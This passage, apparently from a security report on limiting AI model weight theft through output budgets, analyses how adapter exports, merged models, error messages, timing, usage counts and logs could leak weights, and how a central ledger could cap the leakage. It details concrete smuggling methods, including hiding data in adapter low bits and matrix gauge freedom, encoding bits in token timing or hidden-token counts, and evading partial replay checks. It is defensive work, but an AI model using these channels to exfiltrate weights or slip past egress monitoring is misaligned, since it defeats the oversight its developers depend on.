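At rank 32, the adapter has 161,792 × 32 × 80 ≈ 414 million parameters, which take up 828 megabytes at 16 bits each. The file can therefore carry at most as much information as about 390 million sampled tokens can.

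The base model takes up about 141 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, the size of 170 of these files. Compressed to 1 bit per parameter, it would fit into 11 files. At half a bit, the planning figure suggested earlier, it would fit into six. To keep a half-bit copy from leaving within two years, a developer would have to limit output to about 6 megabytes a day. One rank-32 adapter would use up 137 days of that allowance.

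At the same rank, an adapter is larger relative to a small model than to a large one. For a square matrix of width d, a rank-r adapter has 2r/d times as many parameters as the matrix, so doubling the width halves the ratio. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 502* exports a 146-megabyte rank-16 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B. About 55 adapters of this size would equal the base model in size at 16 bits per parameter, compared with about 340 for the 70-billion-parameter model and its rank-16 adapters.

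Mixture-of-experts models can have large adapters too, because they divide their weights among many smaller matrices. At rank 32, an adapter adds 0.8% to the weights in an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, but 2.9% to those in a 4,096 by 1,536 matrix. If the customer trains an adapter on every expert, the file can be several times larger than one for a dense model with the same total number of weights.

### How frozen weights affect the adapter

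Training an adapter uses the base weights without changing them. To work out how to adjust a number in the adapter, the software starts with the error in the model's output and works backwards through every later layer, multiplying by the frozen weights.

Suppose an adapter multiplies an input of 3 by a trainable number b, and the model then multiplies the result by a frozen weight of 0.7. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, the gradient for b is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. A customer who knows the input and sees this gradient can divide by 3 to recover the frozen weight. If the model instead multiplies by two frozen weights, 0.7 and 0.5, the gradient is 1.05, and the customer learns only that their product is 0.35. In a large model, each gradient combines contributions from billions of weights, with non-linear steps in between.

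An exported adapter contains the accumulated effect of many such updates. Its size sets an upper limit on what it reveals about the base model, but the real amount can be much lower, as the first training step shows. In the usual setup, A starts as random numbers and B as zeros. A doesn't change in the first step, because its gradient is multiplied by B. Adam, the standard method for updating weights, divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, which in the first step is the size of the gradient itself. Every number in B therefore moves up or down by almost the same amount.

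For the 70-billion-parameter model at rank 32, B has about 215 million numbers. Each can reveal about one bit, so the 828-megabyte file can reveal about 27 megabytes. Tinker lets customers choose the constant that Adam adds to the divisor, though, and a large constant would preserve more information about the size of each gradient. Further steps also spread the values out and change A, so the limit soon rises. Nobody seems to have measured how many bits about the base model an ordinary adapter contains.

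Some training methods copy base weights into the adapter by design. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) speeds up training by initializing A and B with the strongest components of the frozen matrix instead of random numbers and zeros. If a customer exported such an adapter before training it, the file would contain the best rank-r approximation of every matrix the adapter covers, or the whole matrix if the rank were high enough. A company with a closed model should allow only starting values that don't depend on the base weights.

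### What researchers have recovered from gradients

Gradients can reveal a small network very quickly. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) studies networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit is either on or off for a given input. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which some services provide to explain a model's decisions. This gradient is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on. If it jumps from (2, 1) to (5, −1) as one unit switches on, that unit contributes (3, −2), which reveals all but a few details of its weights.

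Milli and colleagues proved that the number of gradient queries needed for reconstruction doesn't grow with the number of inputs. This fits the counting rule, because the gradient has one number for every input. A gradient query to a network with 1,000 inputs returns 1,000 numbers, whereas an ordinary prediction might be a single number. In their experiments, reconstruction took orders of magnitude fewer queries from gradients than from predictions.

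A customer of a training service has a much harder task. The server computes gradients for the adapter's parameters and combines them over a batch of examples, and the customer sees only their effect on the adapter. A large language model also has dozens of layers.

No published attack seems to have recovered a large base model from exported adapters. A thief would need about 170 rank-32 adapters for the 70-billion-parameter model just to have as many numbers as there are unknown weights, and would then have to solve an enormous system of non-linear equations. A compressed copy would need fewer adapters in principle, but nobody has shown how to extract one from honestly trained adapters. Future methods might succeed, so a developer who wants a guarantee still has to count every export at its full size.

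### Merged models

Instead of keeping the adapter separate, a customer can add it to the base model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* gives the formula as

W_merged = W_base + (B × A) × (alpha / rank)

where alpha is a setting that controls the strength of the adapter. The result is an ordinary model that any compatible software can load. Tinker's merging tool runs on the customer's computer and downloads the public base model separately, so Tinker itself has to send only the adapter.

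A company that sent out merged files for a closed model would be giving the model away. A merged file for the 70-billion-parameter model would be 141 gigabytes and would work without anything else from the company. It would differ from the original only by the adapter's changes, so a single download would defeat any budget based on the size of the weights.

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) shows that an attacker with the full weights of several models, each made by merging a different LoRA adapter into the same hidden base, can remove even those changes and recover the base weights. The method worked on large models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral.

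The method works because each adapter changes a matrix in only a few directions. Suppose each of three adapters changes a different row of a matrix. In the row that the first adapter changed, the second and third models have the same values, which must be the original ones. With only two models, the attacker could see that a row differs but not which version is original. Real adapters usually change every row, but only in r independent directions. If the adapters' directions don't overlap and the numbers are exact, three models are still enough in principle.

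This matters to a developer who releases a safety-tuned model and wants to keep the untuned version secret. It doesn't make separate adapters more dangerous, because their files contain only B and A, with no W term that someone could isolate by comparing them.

### Files written by an intruder

An intruder on a compromised server can write pieces of the base model directly into a file and label it as an accomplice's adapter, without inferring anything from gradients. If nobody checks the contents, six rank-32 files can carry a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model compressed to half a bit per parameter.

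Testing whether the adapter works would force the intruder to hide the data more carefully, but it would not stop them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, replacing the last two bits of each number in the adapter changes that number by at most 2.3%, so the adapter would probably still work. Those bits can hold 104 megabytes per file, so the same theft would take 43 files.

An intruder can also hide data in an adapter by changing its numbers in ways that barely affect its behaviour. For any invertible r by r matrix G, the matrices B × G and G⁻¹ × A have the same product as B and A. At rank 32, this leaves 1,024 numbers free for each of the 560 matrices, enough for about 1.1 megabytes of hidden data per file. A trusted machine could remove this freedom by converting every adapter to a standard form, but to rule out other hidden data it would still need to know what the adapter should contain.

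### What limits on exports cost

A developer who wants to allow some exports can make each file smaller. The table shows how many adapters for the 70-billion-parameter model would add up to 4.4 gigabytes, the size of a half-bit copy of the base.

| Adapter | Size | Files equal to a half-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, all matrices, 16 bits | 26 MB | 171 |
| Rank 8, all matrices, 16 bits | 207 MB | 22 |
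| Rank 32, attention only, 16 bits | 262 MB | 17 |
| Rank 32, all matrices, 4 bits | 207 MB | 22 |
| Rank 32, all matrices, 16 bits | 828 MB | 6 |
| Rank 128, all matrices, 16 bits | 3.3 GB | 2 |

A low rank hinders some kinds of research much less than others. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The results of Morris and colleagues, who trained as few as 13 numbers, support this finding. But training a model on a large body of new text requires more capacity, and a low-rank adapter may stop improving early.

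To save space, a developer would usually do better to lower the adapters' rank and let researchers train all the layers than to restrict adapters to the attention layers. Schulman's team found that attention-only adapters performed worse than ones on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters.

Storing each value in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter as large. As with rounded log-probabilities, this doesn't reduce the total a thief needs, but it lets honest researchers export four times as many files within the same budget. Rounding may damage the adapter, so researchers should be able to test the rounded version on the server before exporting it. Rounding would also erase very small differences between adapters, which matter to someone studying how training changes the weights.

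The developer can also limit the number of exports. A 4.4-gigabyte budget allows five rank-32 adapters at 16 bits. Researchers would quickly run out, because a study that compares ten training methods with three random seeds each produces 30 adapters, or 25 gigabytes. They could run the comparison on the server and export only the best adapter, but other scientists could not examine the rejected ones.

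Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes temporary download links that customers can renew if they expire, so a customer may download the same file more than once. Downloading an unchanged file again reveals nothing new, so the developer could safely count it once, but only if a trusted machine keeps a fixed copy and serves every download from it. Otherwise, an intruder could put different data in the file each time.

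Training checkpoints need separate treatment. Tinker's full training state includes the two running averages that Adam keeps for each adapter parameter, so it is three times as large as the adapter at equal precision. A customer needs these averages to resume training but not to use the finished model. The developer can therefore keep them on the server with little inconvenience to customers who continue training there.

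A delay before each export gives security staff time to notice an intrusion, but it doesn't by itself limit the total amount exported. One rank-32 file a week adds up to 43 gigabytes a year, almost ten times the half-bit copy. As with probes, a human reviewer might not notice stolen weights in the file. Researchers would also have to wait before trying an adapter on their own systems, which would seriously slow their work if each result determines the next experiment.

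### Replaying the training job

A trusted machine can check a file's contents by repeating the training. It needs the training data, the starting values, the order of the examples and all the settings. Tinker already lets customers choose the seed for the starting values.

Replaying a training job takes much more computing than checking a reply. Each training step depends on the result of the one before, so the verifier can't process the whole job in one pass, and a full replay takes as much computing as the original job. If training took two days on eight GPUs, the replay would normally need the same again, and the researcher would wait up to two more days for the file.

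Checking only part of the job takes less compute but is much less reliable. Suppose the server saves its full state every ten steps during a 1,000-step job. The trusted machine can then start from any saved state and repeat the next ten steps. If it checks 20 of the 100 segments at random, it does a fifth of the work. But an intruder can insert stolen data in a single segment, so the check has only a 20% chance of catching them. Over the six files needed for a half-bit copy, the chance of catching at least one insertion rises to 74%.

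As with replies, an intruder can hide some data in rounding differences. These can grow over many training steps, so the verifier has to accept any file that is close enough.

If the trusted machine repeats the whole job, though, it can export its own adapter and discard the one from the untrusted server, without comparing the files. The intruder then can't choose the numbers in the file, and small rounding differences no longer matter. The trusted machine has to hold the base weights, so the developer must protect it at least as well as the original server.

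Reinforcement learning needs an extra check because the model generates its own training text, and an intruder could choose that text to influence the adapter. The trusted machine would have to generate the text itself or check the logged text against the model, as it would for ordinary replies. It would also need a record of every reward, since the customer's program may calculate the rewards on a service like Tinker.

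Replay doesn't remove the information that correct training puts into an adapter, so a customer who chooses the data and settings can still try to learn about the base weights from the file. Replay limits an intruder to roughly what someone querying from outside could do, but the developer still has to decide how many correctly trained adapters to release.

### Leaving the adapter on the server

The most restrictive option is to serve the adapter where the developer trained it. Only the tuned model's replies and scores then count against the output budget. Keeping many adapters is practical because one copy of the base model can serve them all. Tinker's tutorial recommends this arrangement to customers who run their own servers, since the software can load a different adapter for each request.

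If the base model is closed, customers who only want a tuned model lose little without a download of the adapter, because they couldn't run it anyway. They do become dependent on the provider, because they can't move the adapter elsewhere if the provider retires the base model or raises its prices.

Researchers lose more, because they may want to compare adapters' weights or find out which layers changed most, and neither requires running the base model. They could do some of this analysis on the server and take out only the results. Tinker also lets the owner of a training run publish a checkpoint that other users can load without downloading, which could help other scientists repeat a study. On a closed model, they could test the same adapter but not inspect its weights.

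Disabling downloads protects the adapter only if nobody can reach the file another way. Palo Alto Networks found two flaws in Vertex AI that Google has since fixed. One gave a training job access to data beyond its intended scope. The other let a malicious model, once deployed, copy the other models in the same project. The researchers used this second flaw in their own test project to obtain language-model adapters that the console would not let them export.

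Such a theft mainly harms the customer, whose adapter may reveal sensitive information from the training data. The thief could not run the adapter without the closed base model. The copies in the test never passed through the export function, so a count of exports would have stayed at zero, but a limit on all data leaving the provider's machines would have counted them.

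## Error messages, timing and other small channels

Besides text, scores and files, an interface returns errors, bills and progress reports, and the timing of each reply can also carry information. These signals usually carry far fewer bits than an adapter file, but an output budget doesn't limit what can leak through any signal it omits.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) is about how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. Even a program that cannot write files or send messages can encode the data in the customer's bill, because the program's owner gets a copy. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer while another program measures the slowdowns. A developer with secret weights has the same problem in reverse, because the developer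 owns the data and the customer may try to steal it.

Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel, because the system has to send it, and the slowdowns a "covert" channel, because nobody intended them to carry information. Restricting the form of the bill could reduce its capacity to "a few bits or tens of bits". Noise would slow the covert channel but not close it, because a suitable code can still send data reliably, however small the effect on the computer.

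Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. This weakens every output budget because, although the counting rule is proven, the developer has no proof that the list of channels to count is complete.

Lampson proposed letting the customer, instead of the program, determine what goes into each channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

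*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that speculative decoding can leak data through rejected drafts, a channel that is easy to miss. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and a large model keeps only those it accepts. In the paper's tests, the small model ran on the user's device and could read a private document, while the large one ran in the cloud. In 5 of 48 sessions, a secret six-digit code from the document reached the cloud in rejected drafts, although it never appeared in an answer. The paper's own system sends the cloud only pieces of the final answer and keeps a ledger of how much they can reveal. The ledger does not account for timing, so the system's guarantee covers only the content of the messages.

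### Thresholds for slow leaks

The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985 includes a section on acceptable leakage, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second.

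| Rate | 64-bit key | Page of 3,000 characters | One-terabyte weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | 64 seconds | 6.7 hours | 254,000 years |
| 1 bit in ten seconds | 11 minutes | 2.8 days | 2.5 million years |

The thresholds suited secrets about as long as a document. A page leaks in minutes at the "high" rate but takes most of a working day at the acceptable one. Even the lowest threshold is too high for keys, which are much shorter. The same rates are tiny compared with the size of model weights, since one bit per second adds up to about 4 megabytes a year.

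The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledged that no specific policy justified these values and that the right limit depends on the secret. For 64-bit keys used for eight hours, it suggested 0.002 bits per second. For an archive of 10,000 satellite images, it called 10,000 bits per second acceptable, because a thief would get only 18 images an hour. Weights are more like the archive, because a terabyte of weights would take 25 years to leak at that rate.

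A rate that is harmless for one account may be dangerous across a service. If 200,000 accounts each received one hidden bit per second, together they would collect 2.2 gigabytes a day, enough to copy a trillion-parameter model compressed to half a bit per parameter in 29 days.

### What the small channels can carry

An error code from a fixed list of 16 carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A free-text message of 1,000 bytes carries up to 8,000 bits, about as many as 470 sampled tokens. The developer can send only the code and keep the details inside the protected system, but then staff have to help users who can't see why their requests failed.

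Errors can also come quickly, because a failed request may need little computing. At 1,000 errors a second, the 16 codes could carry 43 megabytes a day and the free-text messages 86 gigabytes. The National Computer Security Center recommended delaying error messages, since honest users rarely see them. If each error took a second and the customer could send only one request at a time, the codes would carry at most 43 kilobytes a day.

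A reply's arrival time can carry almost as much information as a token. If the recipient can measure it to one millisecond within a ten-second window, the 10,000 possible times carry up to 13.3 bits, compared with up to 17 for a sampled token. With a clock a thousand times more precise, the maximum rises to 23.3 bits. Network delays make some of these bits unusable, but the developer can be sure of a limit only if a trusted machine releases replies at set times.

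Timing can carry much more when the service streams its replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If the recipient can distinguish 64 different gaps between tokens, each gap carries up to 6 bits, and a 500-token reply carries up to about 3,000. Rinberg and colleagues reduced the hidden capacity of the text to about 0.086 bits per token by checking it, but the gaps could carry about 70 times as much, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

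Usage counts are another channel. A correct count of visible tokens adds no information, because customers can count those tokens themselves. But customers can't check the number of hidden reasoning tokens, so if that number can be anything from 0 to 65,535, an intruder can use it to send 16 bits with every request. Rounding it to the nearest thousand reduces this to about 6 bits but makes bills less exact. A single monthly bill of up to $9,999.99 carries only about 20 bits, which is consistent with Lampson's estimate.

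If the server chooses the random 128-bit ID on each reply, the ID can carry more than seven tokens' worth of data. In Greenblatt's design, the outer data centre assigns the IDs, so an intruder on the inner servers can't hide data in them.

Job status can leak a lot of data because a customer can request it thousands of times. Suppose a training job can be queued, running or finished, and the customer checks once a second for a day. If the server can report any status at any time, the answers carry up to 137,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes. If a trusted machine only lets the status move forwards, the customer learns only when the two changes happened, which is about 32 bits.

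Progress metrics can be a larger channel. A job that reports five 32-bit numbers at each of 1,000 steps sends up to 160,000 bits. Rounding each number to 10 bits and reporting only every tenth step cuts the total to 5,000 bits, but the researcher may then miss a brief jump in the loss that would explain why the training failed.

### Logs from users' own code

Users who run their own code next to the weights, as trusted researchers would on the server that RAND suggests, can write weights to the log with a print statement. They can also crash the program deliberately to put a row of a weight matrix into the error message, and a row of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 16 kilobytes. The developer has given this code access to the weights, so the user doesn't have to break in. The developer should therefore assume that such a user can use the full capacity of every channel, as an intruder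 on a compromised server could.

Keeping the logs inside closes most of this channel but makes it harder for researchers to find mistakes in their code. The code can still send smaller signals through when it crashes and how long it runs, and a choice of 256 exit codes lets it send another 8 bits.

A person can review logs before release, but at 250 words a minute, one megabyte of text takes about 11 hours to read. The National Computer Security Center noted that users can encrypt data before leaking it, so an auditor who finds a covert channel in use can't tell what data leaked, or whether the channel carried only noise. Human review may catch careless leaks, but the developer still has to count every released log at its full size.

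### What eavesdroppers have learned

Studies of AI assistants show that attackers can exploit length and timing in practice, although these studies have mostly recovered information about conversations rather than model weights. Encryption hides the text of a streamed reply but not the size of each packet. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to infer the number of characters in each token, then trained a language model to turn these lengths back into sentences. In tests on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, this method reconstructed the first part of the reply very accurately in 27% of cases and captured its topic in 53%.

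In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to detect questions about money laundering from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Their method worked to some degree on all 28 commercial models they tested and was nearly perfect on many. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten open models had produced a reply, and with about 77% accuracy which of six types of prompt the user had sent. These were controlled tests with a known list of possible answers, so real traffic may be harder to classify.

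At least one attack extracted a datastore rather than conversations. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), researchers did this by observing how many drafted tokens a server accepted at each step of speculative decoding. None of these studies recovered model weights.

These channels still matter for weight security because an intruder could produce the same signals on purpose. The intruder could vary the packets sent to honest customers while an accomplice watches the network. The accomplice wouldn't need an account, so a developer who counted only what suspicious customers receive would miss the theft.

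### Padding and scheduled replies

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against eavesdroppers on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. Random padding, sending tokens in groups of five, and adding fake packets each lowered the classifier's score from about 98% by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Fake packets also typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed replies.

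Random padding could make weight theft easier. If a compromised server chooses ten letters and digits as padding, those characters can carry up to 60 bits, more than three tokens can. Padding every message to the same length with a fixed character avoids this. A trusted machine beyond the egress limit could add the padding so that it doesn't count toward the limit.

A trusted gateway can also release replies on a schedule. If it sends them only on whole seconds, a ten-second window has ten possible arrival times, which carry 3.3 bits instead of 13.3. This delays the average reply by half a second. Holding every reply for the full ten seconds would remove the signal, but customers would wait ten seconds for an answer that took one second to produce. The gateway would also have to count a missed deadline as an error, because an intruder could signal by delaying a reply past it.

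*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests a way to limit one timing leak without delaying every reply. Many services reuse earlier computation when two prompts begin with the same text, so an unusually fast reply can reveal what another user has sent. Services can prevent this by not sharing the saved work between users, but that raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. Yan and Zhang's gateway lets the model run at full speed and delays replies only when someone tries several continuations of the same sensitive text. It also shuffles replies to such requests when they arrive together, because their order can reveal a match. Sixteen replies can arrive in 16! different orders, enough to carry 44 bits.

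In their tests, this reduced the attacks to nearly the level of random guessing. It would not stop an intruder on the server, because the gateway delays all the tokens in a reply by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between them. To close that channel, the gateway would have to release tokens at a fixed pace.

### When side channels are negligible

Greenblatt writes in a proposal for Redwood Research that keeping side channels negligible relative to the data sent openly should be "relatively doable". The figures for ordinary replies support this. A 500-token reply carries up to 8,500 bits, and if the service doesn't stream it, its arrival time adds only 13.3 bits, or 0.16%.

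But timing matters more as the developer compresses the text, so a tighter output budget requires stricter control of timing. At the 0.1 bits per token that Greenblatt hoped for, the same reply takes up 50 bits, and its arrival time adds more than a quarter to that total. If the developer sends ten yes-or-no answers instead, the timing can carry more information than the answers.

Greenblatt's view may also depend on keeping the computers that operate the cable uncompromised, since a byte counter doesn't detect information encoded in the timing of transmissions. Greenblatt would accept large message headers if attackers couldn't hide data in them, but expected that preventing this would be harder than counting every bit.

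A small trusted gateway could meet both conditions by writing the headers itself and sending fixed-size messages at fixed times. It would have to keep sending them even when no customer was waiting for a reply, because an intruder could otherwise signal through the pauses. The link would therefore carry peak traffic at all hours.

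## Keeping one account across queries, users and hosts

A developer that has a ceiling for every return channel still needs to keep a running total of the charges and stop the service when the budget runs out. The total has to cover every user and every machine that holds the weights, for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### How a ledger would work

A trusted gateway between the model's servers and the customers could keep the ledger. It would handle each request in four steps:

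1. Work out the most the response could cost. For a reply of up to 1,000 tokens at 17 bits each, that is 17,000 bits.
2. Reserve that amount. If the budget has less than that left, refuse the request or delay it.
3. Pass on the response and charge for what it used. A reply of 300 tokens plus the marker that ends it costs 5,117 bits.
4. Return the other 11,883 bits to the budget.

The reservation matters when several gateways share one budget. If 10 megabytes are left and two gateways check the balance at the same moment without a reservation, each could approve an 8-megabyte file, overdrawing the budget by 6 megabytes. The developer could also give each gateway its own share in advance. When the budget runs low, the gateways could first stop returning the outputs that use the most of it, such as adapters and then scores, and keep sending text.

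Charging for the actual length may seem unsafe, because the length is itself a signal. It is safe as long as the charges for all the possible responses to a request satisfy

Σ 2^(−charge) ≤ 1

Charging log₂ N bits for each of N possible responses meets this condition exactly. If every request meets it, the same sum over all possible transcripts is also at most 1. Each transcript that fits within a budget of B bits contributes at least 2^(−B) to the sum, so there are at most 2^B such transcripts. By the counting rule, a thief gains at most B bits.

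The condition lets the developer charge fewer bits for common responses if it charges more for rare ones. Suppose a call either succeeds or returns one of 16 error codes. A flat charge would be log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits per call. The developer could instead charge 0.01 bits for a success and 11.2 bits for each error. If 1% of a day's 100,000 calls fail, the total for that day falls from about 409,000 bits to about 12,000. Each error code an intruder used to carry data would still add 11.2 bits to the total.

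The same method works for text. A gateway that runs a weak model could count each token at its compressed length, −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, even if the gateway sends the text uncompressed. At the compression rate researchers reached on real conversations, the average would be about 1.6 bits per token instead of 17.

The ledger also needs an entry for everything else a customer can see. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying the outputs of commercial models, lists what interfaces like OpenAI's and Anthropic's return besides text, including the reason a reply ended, token counts, cache hits, the service tier, a "fingerprint" that identifies the server's setup, the timing of the stream, and errors. The fingerprint counts as 3.3 bits if the gateway picks it from a fixed list of ten, but 48 bits if the server can write any eight letters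 and digits.

### Earlier ways of charging for queries

No AI company seems to have publicly described a ledger that charges each response against a budget for the weights, although one may use such a system privately. Thiergart and colleagues recommend bandwidth accounting but give no charging rules. Researchers have published several related schemes, but most estimate how much a user has learned instead of setting a firm limit.

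*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that warns a model's owner when users have learned too much about the model. It works on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. The monitor trains its own tree on each user's queries and the model's answers, then measures how well that tree separates the categories compared with the original. If it does 60% as well, the monitor reports that the user has extracted 60% of the model. A second version estimates how much of the range of possible inputs the user has covered. Both versions give estimates, so a user with a better attack could know more than the monitor reports.

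*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that makes suspicious users do more computing before they get an answer. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and each step up in difficulty doubles the expected work. To set the difficulty, the service trains up to 250 models on separate parts of its training data and checks how much they disagree about each query. More disagreement means the answer reveals more about the training data. The service adds up this leakage for each user and compares the total with that of a typical honest user.

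In a test on images of handwritten digits, the puzzles raised an honest user's waiting time for 10,000 answers from 74 to 84 seconds. An attacker who sent unrelated photographs had to wait almost six hours. But the puzzles barely slowed the most successful attack, which used realistic digits and so got puzzles no harder than an honest user's. It needed only 8,000 answers, which took 67 seconds instead of 59, to make a copy that was 99.5% accurate.

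Differential privacy has the most developed theory of running accounts. A database that uses it adds noise to its answers, so one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Here ε is the privacy loss, and the losses from successive answers add up. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) distinguishes a filter, which halts the questions before the total loss passes a preset limit, from an odometer, which only tracks the running total. A weight ledger that refuses requests is a kind of filter. According to *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026), researchers have since made these accounts more precise, and some newer filters use the answers the system actually gave.

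The noise itself is less useful for protecting weights. It can hide one person among thousands because the answer hardly depends on that person. A language model's answers depend heavily on its weights, so enough noise to hide the weights would also ruin the answers. Privacy budgets also miss any information that leaks through a channel they don't count. *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, by Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, showed that hostile users could bypass the protections of two differential privacy systems, PINQ and Airavat, through covert channels.

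The closest published design to a per-response weight ledger is Yuan and colleagues' system for protecting a user's private documents. A small model on the user's device reads the document and adjusts the answer of a cloud model that hasn't seen it. For each token, the ledger records how far the adjustment moves the probabilities from the cloud model's. The adjustments stop once the total uses up the answer's budget.

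On school mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, the charges averaged about 100 bits per answer, or 2% of the ceiling for an answer of that length. But a budget of 23 bits still removed almost all the benefit of using the document. These low charges are valid only if the software samples tokens from the probabilities it reports. An intruder on a compromised server can choose the tokens, so a weight ledger has to use charges that satisfy the 2^(−charge) condition.

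### One budget for all users

A limit on each user doesn't limit the total, because users can pool what they receive. Suppose each account can receive 2 megabytes a day and a thief wants a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to one bit per parameter, which takes up 8.8 gigabytes. Extracting it would take 12 years with one account but just over five hours with 20,000.

Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their requests over Anthropic's interface and third-party cloud platforms, and this one mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers. It was collecting answers for distillation, but a thief with an accomplice on the server could use the same kind of network to receive weights. A ledger therefore has to cover the copies of the model that run on other companies' clouds.

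Kesarwani and colleagues measured the effect of pooling when ten users attacked a decision tree at the same time. After 1,000 queries from each user, their monitor estimated that one user had extracted 28% of the model, three together 51%, and five together 69%. An alarm set at 50% per user would have missed all of them. Checking every group is possible but slow, since there are over 8 trillion ways to choose five users from 1,000. The monitor instead builds a group by adding the most informative remaining user at each step, which takes about 5,000 comparisons but may miss the group that has extracted the most.

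If a single budget covers the weights, the developer doesn't have to find out which users are working together. Every response counts towards one total, as if one person had received them all. *DProvDB* (2023) takes a similar approach for databases. It limits the privacy loss to each analyst and also the total loss if all the analysts collude, even though it assumes that rules forbid them from sharing their answers.

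Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Big Bird*, found that separate budgets can fail even when nobody colludes. They studied a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their adverts lead to purchases. The browser gives each advertiser a privacy budget and also limits the total across all advertisers. Suppose several advertisers first run a query that uses little budget, then run one that uses much more only if the first result is high. These larger queries use up the shared limit. A newcomer whose query then fails can infer that the first result was probably high, without using any of its own budget.

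A single global budget doesn't have this problem, because it already counts the answers that caused the refusal. Similarly, a refusal in a weight ledger depends only on responses it has already charged. The refusal may reveal something to one customer about other customers' replies, but it cannot take the total leakage above the budget.

A shared budget lets an attacker shut out honest users. In Tholoniat and colleagues' example, the global budget is 4 and each site's limit is 0.5, so eight fake sites could use up a user's whole budget after a single click. Their solution, which the draft standard has adopted, limits how much of the budget each site can use and how many sites one click can bring in. To keep its service available while the global budget protects the weights, an AI developer could likewise give each customer a quota, with larger quotas for customers whose identity it has checked.

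### How long the budget lasts

A budget that renews itself does not limit the total. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined how Apple collected usage data from Macs. Each item had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total loss of 16 across four uses and renewed that allowance every day, which permitted a loss of 5,840 over a year.

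A developer can still use a daily allowance to spread out its budget, provided that a lifetime total also applies. The lifetime should run until the weights are no longer worth stealing, which may be long after the developer stops offering the model to customers. Nobody can know that date in advance, so if the weights keep their value longer than expected, the developer has to stretch the remaining budget instead of starting a new one.

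A lightly retrained model should share its predecessor's output budget. Suppose a thief needs 4.4 gigabytes for a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to half a bit per parameter, and already has 3 gigabytes. The developer then releases an update made by merging an 828-megabyte adapter into the weights. If the developer also resets the budget to 4.4 gigabytes, the thief can collect the missing 1.4 gigabytes and the whole adapter, and still have more than 2 gigabytes of budget left.

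In the watermark experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, light training changed fewer than 3% of the watermark's bits, which is some indirect evidence that data stolen earlier stays useful after such training. Rearranging the weights doesn't make it safe to reset the budget either, because a thief may be able to realign the pieces.

A model trained from a new random starting point can have its own budget, but the old model's account has to stay open for as long as its weights are valuable. If an original model and its retrained version run side by side, they should share an account.

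### Comparing the ledger with the hosts' traffic

An intruder who controls the machine that keeps the ledger can send out a gigabyte and record a kilobyte. Keeping the ledger on a separate gateway prevents this, but the gateway records only the data that passes through it. A meter on the outgoing cables counts all the data they carry, but can't distinguish a reply to a customer from a piece of the weights.

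When all the data passes both counters, the smaller reading limits how much a thief could have taken. Suppose the ledger shows 1.83 gigabytes a day and the meter, which includes packet headers, shows 2.1. Stealing a 141-gigabyte weight file would then take at least about 77 days according to the ledger and 67 according to the meter. Using both doesn't raise the minimum above 77 days, because they measure the same data. But if someone has tampered with the ledger, the meter's 67-day minimum still holds.

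The total has to include data sent over every route out of the building. An administrator who works through a remote desktop at 1 megabit per second for eight hours receives 3.6 gigabytes, about twice as much as all the customers in this example. If that connection bypasses the gateway, those 3.6 gigabytes have to be added to the gateway's count, which brings the day's total to 5.4 gigabytes.

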